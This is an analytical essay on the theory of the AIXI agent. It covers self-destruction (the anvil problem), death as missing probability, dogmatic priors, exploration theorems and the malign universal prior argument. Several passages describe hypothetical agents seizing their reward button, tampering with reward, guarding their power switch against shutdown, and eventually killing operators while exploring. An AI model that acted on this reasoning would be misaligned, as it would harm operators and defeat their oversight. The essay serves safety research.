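In a more careful version of the argument, AIXI seizes its reward button and keeps pressing it until it runs out of electricity, because its model of the world doesn't connect the power cord with its ability to keep choosing actions. AIXI could already have hurt someone while getting to the button. More importantly, this version works only if AIXI cannot foresee its own destruction.

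### The anvil

In 2003 Yudkowsky offered to show that a training strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity. *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry by Fox, quotes his 2008 prediction that AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". Yudkowsky said the same of AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, because he thought neither agent could model an outside event changing its own computations. *The Problem with AIXI* describes the same Cartesian fault.

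The comment makes a claim about what AIXI can represent and a prediction about what it will do. AIXI's definition is enough to establish the claim, but not the prediction. The claim follows because the maxima in AIXI's formula are based on the assumption that it will keep picking the best action until the last step, whatever happens to the machine.

Laurent Orseau, who devised the delusion box with Mark Ring, said in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that even a traditional agent can foresee an anvil killing it "in some sense". Because its cameras and motors are part of the environment, it can predict that an anvil will crush them, and that afterwards it will receive no information or reward and affect nothing. He said the traditional framework is safe to use as long as we can treat the skull as unbreakable and the brain as immune to ageing, drugs, heat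 and magnetic fields.

On this account, AIXI can predict the consequence of an anvil flattening the whole robot, even though it has the wrong cause. An event that spares the body but alters the processor is harder for it to handle. Suppose an action yields a little extra reward but also scrambles the chip that picks the actions. AIXI counts the extra reward but assumes that it will choose just as well afterwards, so it ignores all the reward it would lose by choosing worse. Orseau added that source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and that an agent has trouble noticing when something has rewritten its memory.

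"Just to see what happens" is a claim about exploration, and a simple model shows what it requires. Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per step and dropping the anvil costs it one step's reward. It gives probability $w$ to hypotheses on which the anvil brings a reward of 1 forever, and probability $d$ to hypotheses on which no reward ever comes again. Otherwise nothing changes. Dropping the anvil is the better choice if

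$$\gamma\left[w+\tfrac12(1-w-d)\right]>\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w-d>\frac{1}{\gamma}-1$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the jackpot has to be about one percentage point more probable than the disaster. AIXI's definition doesn't settle whether it is. An agent that has watched anvils flatten things should find the disaster more likely, but under some hypotheses that fit the same experience, its outputs would move objects by some other route once its clumsy body was gone. Yudkowsky gave no reason to think such hypotheses would outweigh the obvious one.

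### Missing probability as death

Hypotheses on which no percept follows an action are already in AIXI's class, because its candidate environments are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a definition. The chance that the agent dies at step $t$ in environment $\nu$ is the probability missing at that step:

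$$L_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

A policy needs the latest percept before it can produce the next action, so if no percept arrives the agent never acts again.

They then prove that a reward maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like a state in which it gets zero reward forever. The proof constructs a second environment that adds one percept to the original. This percept has reward 0, receives all the missing probability, and repeats forever once it appears. Every policy has the same value in both environments. Death is worth zero because the sum of rewards has no further terms, not because a designer chose that value.

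Fox's entry repeats Yampolskiy and Fox's 2012 statement that the AIXI formalism "completely ignores" damage to the agent. This is too strong for the usual current definition of AIXI. AIXI has no concept of a broken processor, but it can assign a high probability to receiving no further input after a particular action.

Whether it avoids such an action depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose an agent gets a constant reward of 0.5 per step for as long as it lives. With rewards between 0 and 1, living forever has a value of 0.5 and dying has a value of 0, so the agent prefers to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the value of living to −0.5 but leaves the value of dying at 0, so the agent prefers to die. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences because every possible future receives it, but here the futures in which the agent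 is dead don't receive it.

Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death. If all rewards are negative and an action that brings certain and immediate death is available, the agent takes such an action. They write that the reward range "parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive".

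Neither theorem covers an action that risks death without making it certain. Suppose the agent in the example has an alternative that gives a reward of 1 per step instead of 0.5, but carries some chance of death at every step, before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes the alternative if the chance of death is below about 9 percent per step. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is about 1 percent. So an agent with positive rewards doesn't put survival above everything else, and it will accept large risks if it looks only a short way ahead.

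How strongly AIXI avoids death also depends on the exact formula. Hutter's older version for a fixed lifetime avoids it more strongly than the newer one, provided rewards are positive, because only programs that print every percept up to the last step contribute to an action's score. For example, if a plan in a ten-step life earns 1 on each of the first nine steps and then kills the agent, the newer value function gives the plan 9. The older formula gives it 0 because no complete ten-step history exists.

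### How surviving makes AIXI less cautious

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying, but it can never observe its own death, the one event that would show the danger to be real. Every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, constructed by rescaling the percept probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the risky environment against its twin never rise, and fall each time AIXI survives a step on which it could have died.

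Suppose the true chance of death is 10 percent per step and the program for the safe twin is 5 bits longer, so that AIXI starts with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of danger. Each step it survives multiplies those odds by 0.9. After 33 steps they are about even. After 100 steps they are nearly 1,200 to 1 in favour of safety, and AIXI, if it considers only these two candidates, puts its chance of dying on the next step below 0.01 percent, although the true chance is still 10 percent. Only about one in 38,000 such agents would survive that long, but every survivor would make the same error.

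Seeing anvils crush other machines doesn't correct the error, because the twins assign the same relative probabilities to everything AIXI can see. Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on its actual path goes to zero in the long run, however dangerous that path is. This result is informative only for histories in which AIXI keeps surviving.

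AIXI can still be cautious about dangers to which it has never exposed itself. In one example, AIXI can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. As long as it never jumps, the environment where jumping is dangerous and an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe predict the same percepts, so their relative odds stay where the prior set them. AIXI loses caution only about risks that it keeps taking and surviving. This is awkward for a machine in a laboratory, because a series of near misses that would frighten a person makes AIXI bolder.

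This result gives the argument from quiet tampering some support that its proponents don't usually claim. An agent that has kept its reward at the maximum for a long time, despite dangers that would have ended its percepts, comes to believe the arrangement is safe and sees less to gain from fortifying it. But the effect doesn't extend to the risk that an operator notices the tampering and resets the memory cell, because the agent survives a reset, sees its reward fall, and can learn how often resets happen.

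### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI fails to model its own processor because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, which is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, as a single sequence. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had mostly assumed that it would fail, so they designed more elaborate alternatives without analysing it in detail.

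Joint AIXI learns from its own choices. When it considers an action $a_t$, it reweights each hypothesis $\nu_i$ by how well that hypothesis predicted the history up to and including the action:

$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the prior weight and $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over whole histories. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, machines of this kind touch a certain cable with probability 0.1, and touching it is fatal. Under the second, they touch it with probability 0.9, and touching it is harmless. Ordinary AIXI doesn't count its own action as evidence, so it assigns even odds to the two hypotheses when considering whether to touch the cable. Joint AIXI does count the action it is considering as evidence, so it assigns odds of 9 to 1 that the cable is harmless. Making the actions part of the world therefore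 doesn't by itself make an agent careful. Joint AIXI's reasoning is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what follows.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never converges on this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of rewards falls to zero. The probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture assigns to the same run never falls below a fixed positive value, because the mixture includes this environment, which predicts every reward correctly.

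The proof uses actions chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. Wyeth and Hutter justify this by noting that an AIXI-like agent's choices come from a process outside its own class of hypotheses, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them. But the bad sequences are all uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The best policy in this environment is to output 1 forever. That sequence is computable, and joint AIXI does learn the rule when it follows it.

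They also prove that a small change, normalisation, restores learning in every deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts whatever actions the agent takes. Normalisation divides the probabilities of all possible next symbols by their total so that they add up to one. Whether it also restores learning in noisy environments is an open question, and they doubt that it does.

The two theorems apply to the same bad sequence. On it, the normalised probability of the correct reward approaches 1, but the raw probability does not. This can happen only if the raw probabilities do not add up to one, so the shortfall must be missing probability rather than belief in the wrong reward. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI would learn which reward it would receive if it lived, but its estimated chance of dying first would not converge to zero. Normalising fixes this by removing the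 missing probability, but that also removes the agent's only way of representing its death as an end to percepts.

None of these results concerns the anvil problem, and Wyeth and Hutter don't prove that AIXI or joint AIXI would damage itself. They also leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which enlarges the class of hypotheses with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This lets the agent consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself, which ordinary AIXI cannot do. A program can approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that improve over time, but the exact agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how that agent would treat improvements to itself.

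Orseau and Ring went furthest by dropping the boundary between agent and environment altogether. They asked which initial setting of a block of memory, inside a given world, leads to the best future. Orseau defended this generality to Muehlhauser by saying that it reflects the real world, where an AI might split itself across many machines. Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that the approach is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

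### Missing probability as ignorance

Interpreting missing probability as a chance of death is open to doubt. AIXI's candidates include programs that stop making predictions, but only because no algorithm can identify and exclude them all, and a program that stops isn't necessarily predicting that anything will end. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the same two researchers write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next.

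On this reading, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. Each distribution divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations of the history. The agent uses the lowest expected reward that any of them gives, a value known as a Choquet integral. The agent therefore assumes the worst about whatever the hypotheses leave undetermined.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, as for AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is zero reward forever. Death has the same value, so the two readings lead to identical choices.

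Reading missing probability as death and reading it as ignorance give different values when 0 is not the lowest possible reward. *Value Under Ignorance* uses an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a perilous action that gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. Always choosing the perilous action has a value of 2/3 if missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the value is 4/3, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The table also shows the values when 1 is subtracted from both rewards and both readings use the new scale.

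| Possible rewards | Reading of the gap | Always safe | Always perilous | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 1.33 | Perilous |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 0.33 | Perilous |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 0.33 | Perilous |

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the choice of the agent that expects death, but not that of the agent that assumes the worst case. Adding a constant to every reward moves the worst case by the same amount, so it cannot affect how the second agent compares policies. In the earlier example, where that agent receives a steady 0.5 per step, subtracting 1 makes living worth −0.5 and a complete gap worth −1, the lowest value on the new scale. The agent therefore still avoids the gap and does not show the suicidal behavior that Martin and colleagues describe.

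Assuming the worst about the gap is a choice, however, and the paper concedes that ignorance alone doesn't justify it. An agent that assumed the best would value the gap at a reward of 1 forever, so if it was earning 0.5, it would seek any action after which its hypotheses predicted no more percepts. The formalism lets AIXI represent the end of its percepts, but whether AIXI seeks or avoids that end depends on conventions the designer picks.

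### Could a designer rely on self-destruction, or remove it?

Martin and colleagues suggest deliberately using the suicidal version. An agent whose rewards are all negative would try to end its percepts, so once it became competent enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They call this a tripwire, and its advantage is that nobody has to specify a forbidden act or watch for it. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, since somebody has to give it a way to die that doesn't harm others. A suicidal robot might start a fire, or attack a guard to get itself shot.

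The theorem on suicide applies to an agent that already knows which actions are fatal. AIXI would have to learn this, and by the paper's own results about learning, every attempt it survived would lower its estimate that such attempts work. Anyone could also disable the tripwire by adding 1 to the rewards.

Training could probably prevent much of AIXI's accidental self-destruction. Designers can lower the reward whenever sensors register strain or heat, and AIXI can learn to avoid those signals long before it understands what they indicate. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* argues that an agent of this type can learn to defend itself when it can represent harm to itself as some other bad outcome. For example, suppose somebody turns the machine off for an hour and thieves take the goods it earns reward for guarding. The machine sees the clock jump forward and its reward drop,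 so it has a reason to guard the power switch even without knowing that the switch controls its own thinking.

Permanent death is harder to teach. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares an agent that has often been switched off and on again to a patient coming out of a coma, who can work out that there is a gap in their experience. But the agent has woken up every time, so its history contains no evidence about permanent shutdown. Operators can give it a very low reward after each suspension to teach it to avoid them, though this may be expensive. Without that penalty, each interruption only adds another survival to the agent's history.

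A designer could also change AIXI's definition. Fox's entry notes an argument that carefully redefining how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen may solve the anvil problem in practice. Suppose a technician's probe makes the robot's arm jerk. Ordinary AIXI finds the jerk in its record of past actions and takes it as given. The revised agent ignores that record, recalculates from its percepts alone what it would have done at each step, and compares this with what its camera shows the arm doing. It can then learn that the arm stops following its choices when the probe is on, which is an ordinary computable fact about the environment. After a few harmless demonstrations, it has grounds to expect that an anvil would permanently cut the connection between its choices and the arm.

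Part of this has been proved. Under any computable interference with its actions, the revised agent earns the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were one of the rules of its environment. The argument that extends this result from probes to anvils is informal. It also assumes that the machine recalculates its past choices correctly, which no physical approximation of AIXI would always do.

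So self-destruction is a fault that a designer can probably reduce, and few designers would want to keep it. To serve as protection, it would have to happen before the agent did any damage, but an agent able to take control of its reward has already survived long enough to learn a good deal about machines. It would also have to work every time. Suppose each machine had a 99 percent chance of destroying itself early enough, independently of the others. If people built a hundred of them, the chance that at least one would fail to do so is about 63 percent, even if nobody tried to repair the fault after the first few broke.

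## How far AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior

AIXI's prior depends on which universal Turing machine serves as the reference computer. So "AIXI" names a family of agents, one for each machine, and two of them can act differently after the same history.

The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs after reading a compiler of fixed length, so changing the machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, its total number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. A poor choice of machine therefore adds a limited number of errors, however long the sequence runs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, likewise notes that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate.

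In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. A predictor can correct its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief about an untried action forever.

### A prior that enforces a policy

A prior counts as universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight and a program can approximate those weights from below. This requirement is loose enough that one can shrink all the weights of an ordinary universal mixture, give the freed weight to any single environment in the class, and still have a universal mixture.

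Leike and Hutter use this freedom as follows. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "keep the motors off", an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Define a punishing environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. From the first departure onwards, $\nu$ returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step. They call this state hell. The dogmatic prior is the mixture

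$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Suppose AIXI has followed $\pi$ up to now. Both components gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights where they started. If AIXI departs now, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. If it keeps to $\pi$, both components predict the same expected reward, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. Hence

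$$\text{value of departing}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\;<\;\varepsilon\;<\;V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\;\le\;\text{value of staying}$$

The theorem's only condition on the policy $\pi$ is the third inequality, which requires $\pi$'s expected reward, given the history so far, to be above $\varepsilon$. Whenever that holds, the action $\pi$ prescribes is AIXI's only optimal action. The last column of the table gives the length of the compiler that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one.

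| $\varepsilon$ | Weight on the punishing environment | Most that AIXI can expect from departing | Extra bits for ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10 |

Suppose a robot runs AIXI with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a prior that enforces "keep the motors off". Its operators give it a reward of 0.3 per step while it stands still and would give 0.9 for fetching parts. Under $\xi$ alone, the robot would expect 0.8 from trying to fetch something. Under the dogmatic prior it expects 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008, so it stands still. The real environment doesn't punish movement, but the robot never moves and so never finds this out. To get it moving by changing rewards, the operators would have to reduce the reward for standing still until the robot expected less than 0.008 per step from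 it.

The enforced policy can be poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right averages one third per bit. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior keeps following that policy, even though random guessing would average one half.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Their machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All keys have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same expected percepts. Every policy is then optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

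### Why optimality does not narrow the choice

These agents are optimal in the same senses that Hutter proved AIXI to be, so they cannot be dismissed as defective versions of it. AIXI is guaranteed the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only when the same machine defines both the agent and the measure. If different machines define them, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine whose measure gives that policy almost the highest possible score.

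A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not use the prior's weights. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose a rival policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment. The proof constructs another environment in which $\pi$ does better. Since the two policies perform differently, there is a history $h'$ after which they choose different actions. The new environment replays the percepts of $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. A program for this environment needs to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there,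 so it does not dominate $\pi$. The same argument applies to a policy of standing still, a policy of pressing random buttons and a policy of attacking the operators.

### What this rules out about harm

Leike and Hutter do not apply their theorems to harm, but the theorems imply that if a motionless robot harms nobody in a given setting, there is no valid proof that AIXI harms people there within its first million steps whichever universal machine defines it. Every policy has an expected reward above zero after every history, because some environments consistent with the history give reward from then on whatever the agent does. Only finitely many histories fit into a million steps, so some positive $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all these expected rewards. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that $\varepsilon$ keeps the motors off for a million steps in any environment.

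By the same argument, if some computable policy would kill the operators in a given laboratory, then AIXI follows that policy for some machine, and no proof can show that AIXI is harmless there for every machine. The mathematical proof of harm that the LessWrong sceptic demanded in 2012 is likewise impossible until somebody names a machine or restricts the choice. Cohen and Hutter's argument about the camera is unaffected, because one of its assumptions excludes a large built-in bias in the agent's beliefs about reward.

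Long experience does not remove the problem for the dogmatic prior, because the weight on the punishing environment is the same after a billion steps as at the start. AIXI does learn the true value of the policy it follows, so the prior can lock it only into policies that keep earning some reward. But it is not guaranteed to learn the value of anything it doesn't try. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 extension of the theory, proves a similarly limited result, that its agents converge to policies that are best responses to their own subjective beliefs.

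Operators could move the robot's arm by force. Any percept other than a blank one with zero reward would then refute $\nu$, and the ordinary mixture would determine the robot's behaviour. But the prior could equally well have been built around an environment that punishes only departures after step ten million, and forced movement that ended before then would not refute it.

Experience does help in one important class of environments, those where every state can be reached from every other, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. The agent's value then converges to the best attainable. Nothing in such an environment is irreversible, so it cannot contain hell or a fatal anvil. This makes it a poor model of a laboratory, where an agent could be destroyed.

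Restricting the choice to "natural" machines is more promising, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, which failed because the ranking he sought does not exist. They also consider accepting only machines that have short compilers to and from a reference machine, but note that the choice of reference machine would still be arbitrary.

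Even with an agreed reference machine, requiring short compilers excludes fewer priors than one would like. It does exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of a million steps makes every ordinary program a million bits longer. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.001$ makes them only 10 bits longer. A compiler in the other direction has to include a program for the enforced policy, so the requirement excludes policies that take many bits to describe. But "keep the motors off" takes very few bits, and a harmful policy can also be short, because a brief program can search for plans, as AIXItl does.

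Still, both constructions start from a machine that somebody designed to produce the bad behaviour. In an ordinary programming language, "any movement brings reward 0 forever" is about as long as "any movement brings reward 1 forever". If each has weight $w$ and the agent now earns $v$ per step, the two together change the value of moving by

$$w(1-v)-wv=w(1-2v)$$

They encourage an agent that earns less than half the maximum to experiment and discourage one that earns more, but $w$ is tiny and neither effect resembles dogma. Extreme lock-in therefore seems unlikely for a machine chosen with no particular policy in mind. This is a plausibility argument, and a theorem about harm would have to be proved for the particular machine.

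### Exploring enough to escape the prior

Lock-in persists because AIXI stops testing its beliefs, so one remedy is an agent that explores more. Lattimore and Hutter defined what such an agent should achieve. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Strong asymptotic optimality requires that the gap between the best value attainable from the agent's present position and the value its own policy attains shrink to zero over time. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Orseau showed that AIXI does not achieve even the weak version.

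Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, achieves weak asymptotic optimality for any choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves it, provided there is a fixed limit on how far ahead it looks. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. The paper leaves open whether an agent without such a limit could also achieve strong asymptotic optimality.

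The definition compares the agent's performance only with the best possible from its current situation. An agent in a trap with no exit therefore counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this loophole matters. If the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some point, the agent has no recurring and recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than some fixed probability.

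The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that it stops trying some plan after finitely many attempts. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the next attempt and then gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, and the agent cannot tell the two apart because it never makes that attempt. In the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 each time the situation recurs, and the agent keeps falling short of it. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

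If each attempt has at least a fixed chance of causing the event, the event eventually happens. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the event has not happened is about 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The theorem does not limit how long the event takes to happen, because it does not limit how rarely the agent makes the attempts.

Cohen and colleagues focus mainly on the event "the agent gets destroyed". They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach that event, since anything able to act freely in the physical world can normally destroy itself. But their theorem covers every event definable from the agent's history, which can include "the agent kills its operator" if the percepts would reveal the death. An asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting chances to kill its operator will therefore eventually do so, and it needs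 no motive other than finding out whether this increases its reward. They prove nearly the same result for weakly optimal agents, but the chances must recur with some minimum frequency.

AIXI escapes this theorem because it can decide that a further test is not worth the cost. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from that step on, and there is an even chance that the step never comes. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the agent gives probability 1/4 to action 1 paying immediately, so a single test is worth

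$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$$

This is more than the 0.5 from never testing. Now suppose the agent tests action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 will never give reward rises to 102/103, and another test is worth at most about 0.455. The agent goes back to action 0 permanently, so if action 1 starts giving reward at step 150, the agent never finds out.

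Cohen and colleagues call this kind of caution reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. An agent that explores enough to overcome any prior will eventually try lethal actions too, whereas AIXI may leave them untried, but only if its prior and experience happen to discourage them. One way to avoid both problems is to let a trusted mentor do the exploring.

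### Hypotheses that contain other agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be "malign" even when nobody has tampered with it. The date comes from *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. If Christiano is right, choosing a natural machine does not guarantee sensible beliefs.

The argument begins with very short programs that simulate entire universes with simple laws. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes. To serve as a hypothesis, such a program also needs a rule for which part of its universe to print. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the example of reading one cell at regular intervals in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid. Inhabitants who discover that their physics is simple can work out that their behaviour contributes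 to the universal prior. If they want to influence other worlds, they can try to make the printed output match what some important predictor elsewhere is observing. Their program gains weight with every correct prediction. At a crucial decision, they change the output to suit their own aims.

For AIXI the output includes rewards, so such a hypothesis could work like the dogmatic prior. Everything would look normal, but AIXI would expect punishment if it acted against the simulators' wishes. Whether its makers came to harm would then depend on what the simulators wanted.

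These hypotheses compete with the true one, which is not especially short either. It must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the position of one sensor on one planet. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that the need to specify the sensor's position persuaded him to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's method does not assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor. The data could just as well come from inside a star, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to rule this out. Simulators care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis already implies much of that information.

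Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai in which a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of the predictor's world, each with roughly the same weight as the real world, so that together they far outweigh it. But singling out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, so they outweigh the real world only if singling out the real planet takes about as many bits.

Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants could not control the output. In the simplest setting, a Turing machine writes its output to a tape that nothing inside the simulated universe can read. Even inhabitants who understood their physics perfectly might know nothing about the output rule. Cohen's example, in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, is a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities,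 about $10^{38}$, and the inhabitants would have no basis for favouring one over another, however intelligent they were.

Christiano replied that the inhabitants can ignore the rules they cannot influence and aim at many of the others at once, for example by building enormous structures or producing the most energetic events in their universe. He added that the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty, because a rule that reads off one camera on Earth is itself complicated and arbitrary. He also thought that assuming the inhabitants make the attempt would add little to the hypothesis's length, about 7 bits if a civilisation makes it with a probability of only 1 percent. Cohen answered that sensible agents do not gamble resources when they can never learn whether the gamble worked, and that each departure from sensible behaviour adds bits.

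Christiano is right that the fair comparison is between the simulators' output rule and the camera's, and that not knowing the exact rule doesn't make every attempt worthless. But this doesn't show that many civilisations would try.

Another objection is that the simulators would have to understand the predictor well enough to manipulate it, even though it uses a prior far beyond anything they could compute. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior takes less computing power than using it. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post replied that such differences are common, because algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry depends little on Solomonoff's method. If so, replacing the universal prior would not remove the worry.

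Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and allow a great deal of computing, and that its inhabitants must care a lot about worlds they will never see. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. If it gives a 10 percent chance of interference at each such moment, 50 uneventful ones cut its odds against the honest hypothesis by a factor of about 190. Dai answers that the simulators can keep starting new simulations from the latest undisturbed point, so the total weight need not shrink. Wyeth expects important moments to become rarer and the agent to learn eventually that nobody interferes, though the possibility of interference could affect its decisions for many years before then. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Both sides are estimating the lengths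 of programs that nobody has written, and the answer may depend on the choice of universal machine.

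## What a proof of harm must define, and one recent theorem

Even with an agreed universal machine, a proof that AIXI harms people would need a definition of harm, and AIXI's formula contains only actions, observations and rewards. Suppose that in one laboratory an operator presses the reward key whenever the agent's work is good. In another, the operator is dead, a motor presses the key at the same moments, and a screen in front of the camera shows the operator at work. The agent receives the same observations and rewards in both, so no function of its history can distinguish them.

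Whoever writes the proof must therefore look inside the environment. They can choose a program that models the laboratory, mark the part of its memory that records whether the operator is alive, and work out how AIXI's actions affect it. AIXI doesn't need to know about the mark. But the mark is an extra input to the proof, a point made in one reply to the 2012 demand for a proof. There are at least three ways to choose it.

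### Three ways to define harm

One way to define harm is to write down a true reward function, which scores every outcome by how good it is for people, and count harm as a loss on that scale. The definition must also say what the loss is measured against, because an agent that cures one disease when it could have cured two has hurt nobody. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a counterfactual definition, on which a decision harms a person who would have been better off without it, and a causal definition, on which the decision has to be a cause of the harm. The paper's formal version needs a causal model, a measure of how good the situation is and a baseline decision for comparison. A mismatch between the agent's reward and the true one does not prove harm by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission from the agent's reward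 is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

Another way is to list events that must not happen, such as the operator's death. This avoids having to weigh a death against a cure, and some safety proofs for modified versions of AIXI use this approach. But the list omits any harm its author didn't think of. Each event on it also needs a precise test and a limit on its probability, and the tests can be very long. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) defines a formal specification as a program that checks whether other programs comply, and mentions a conjecture that many tasks need more than a million lines. It notes that the EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal.

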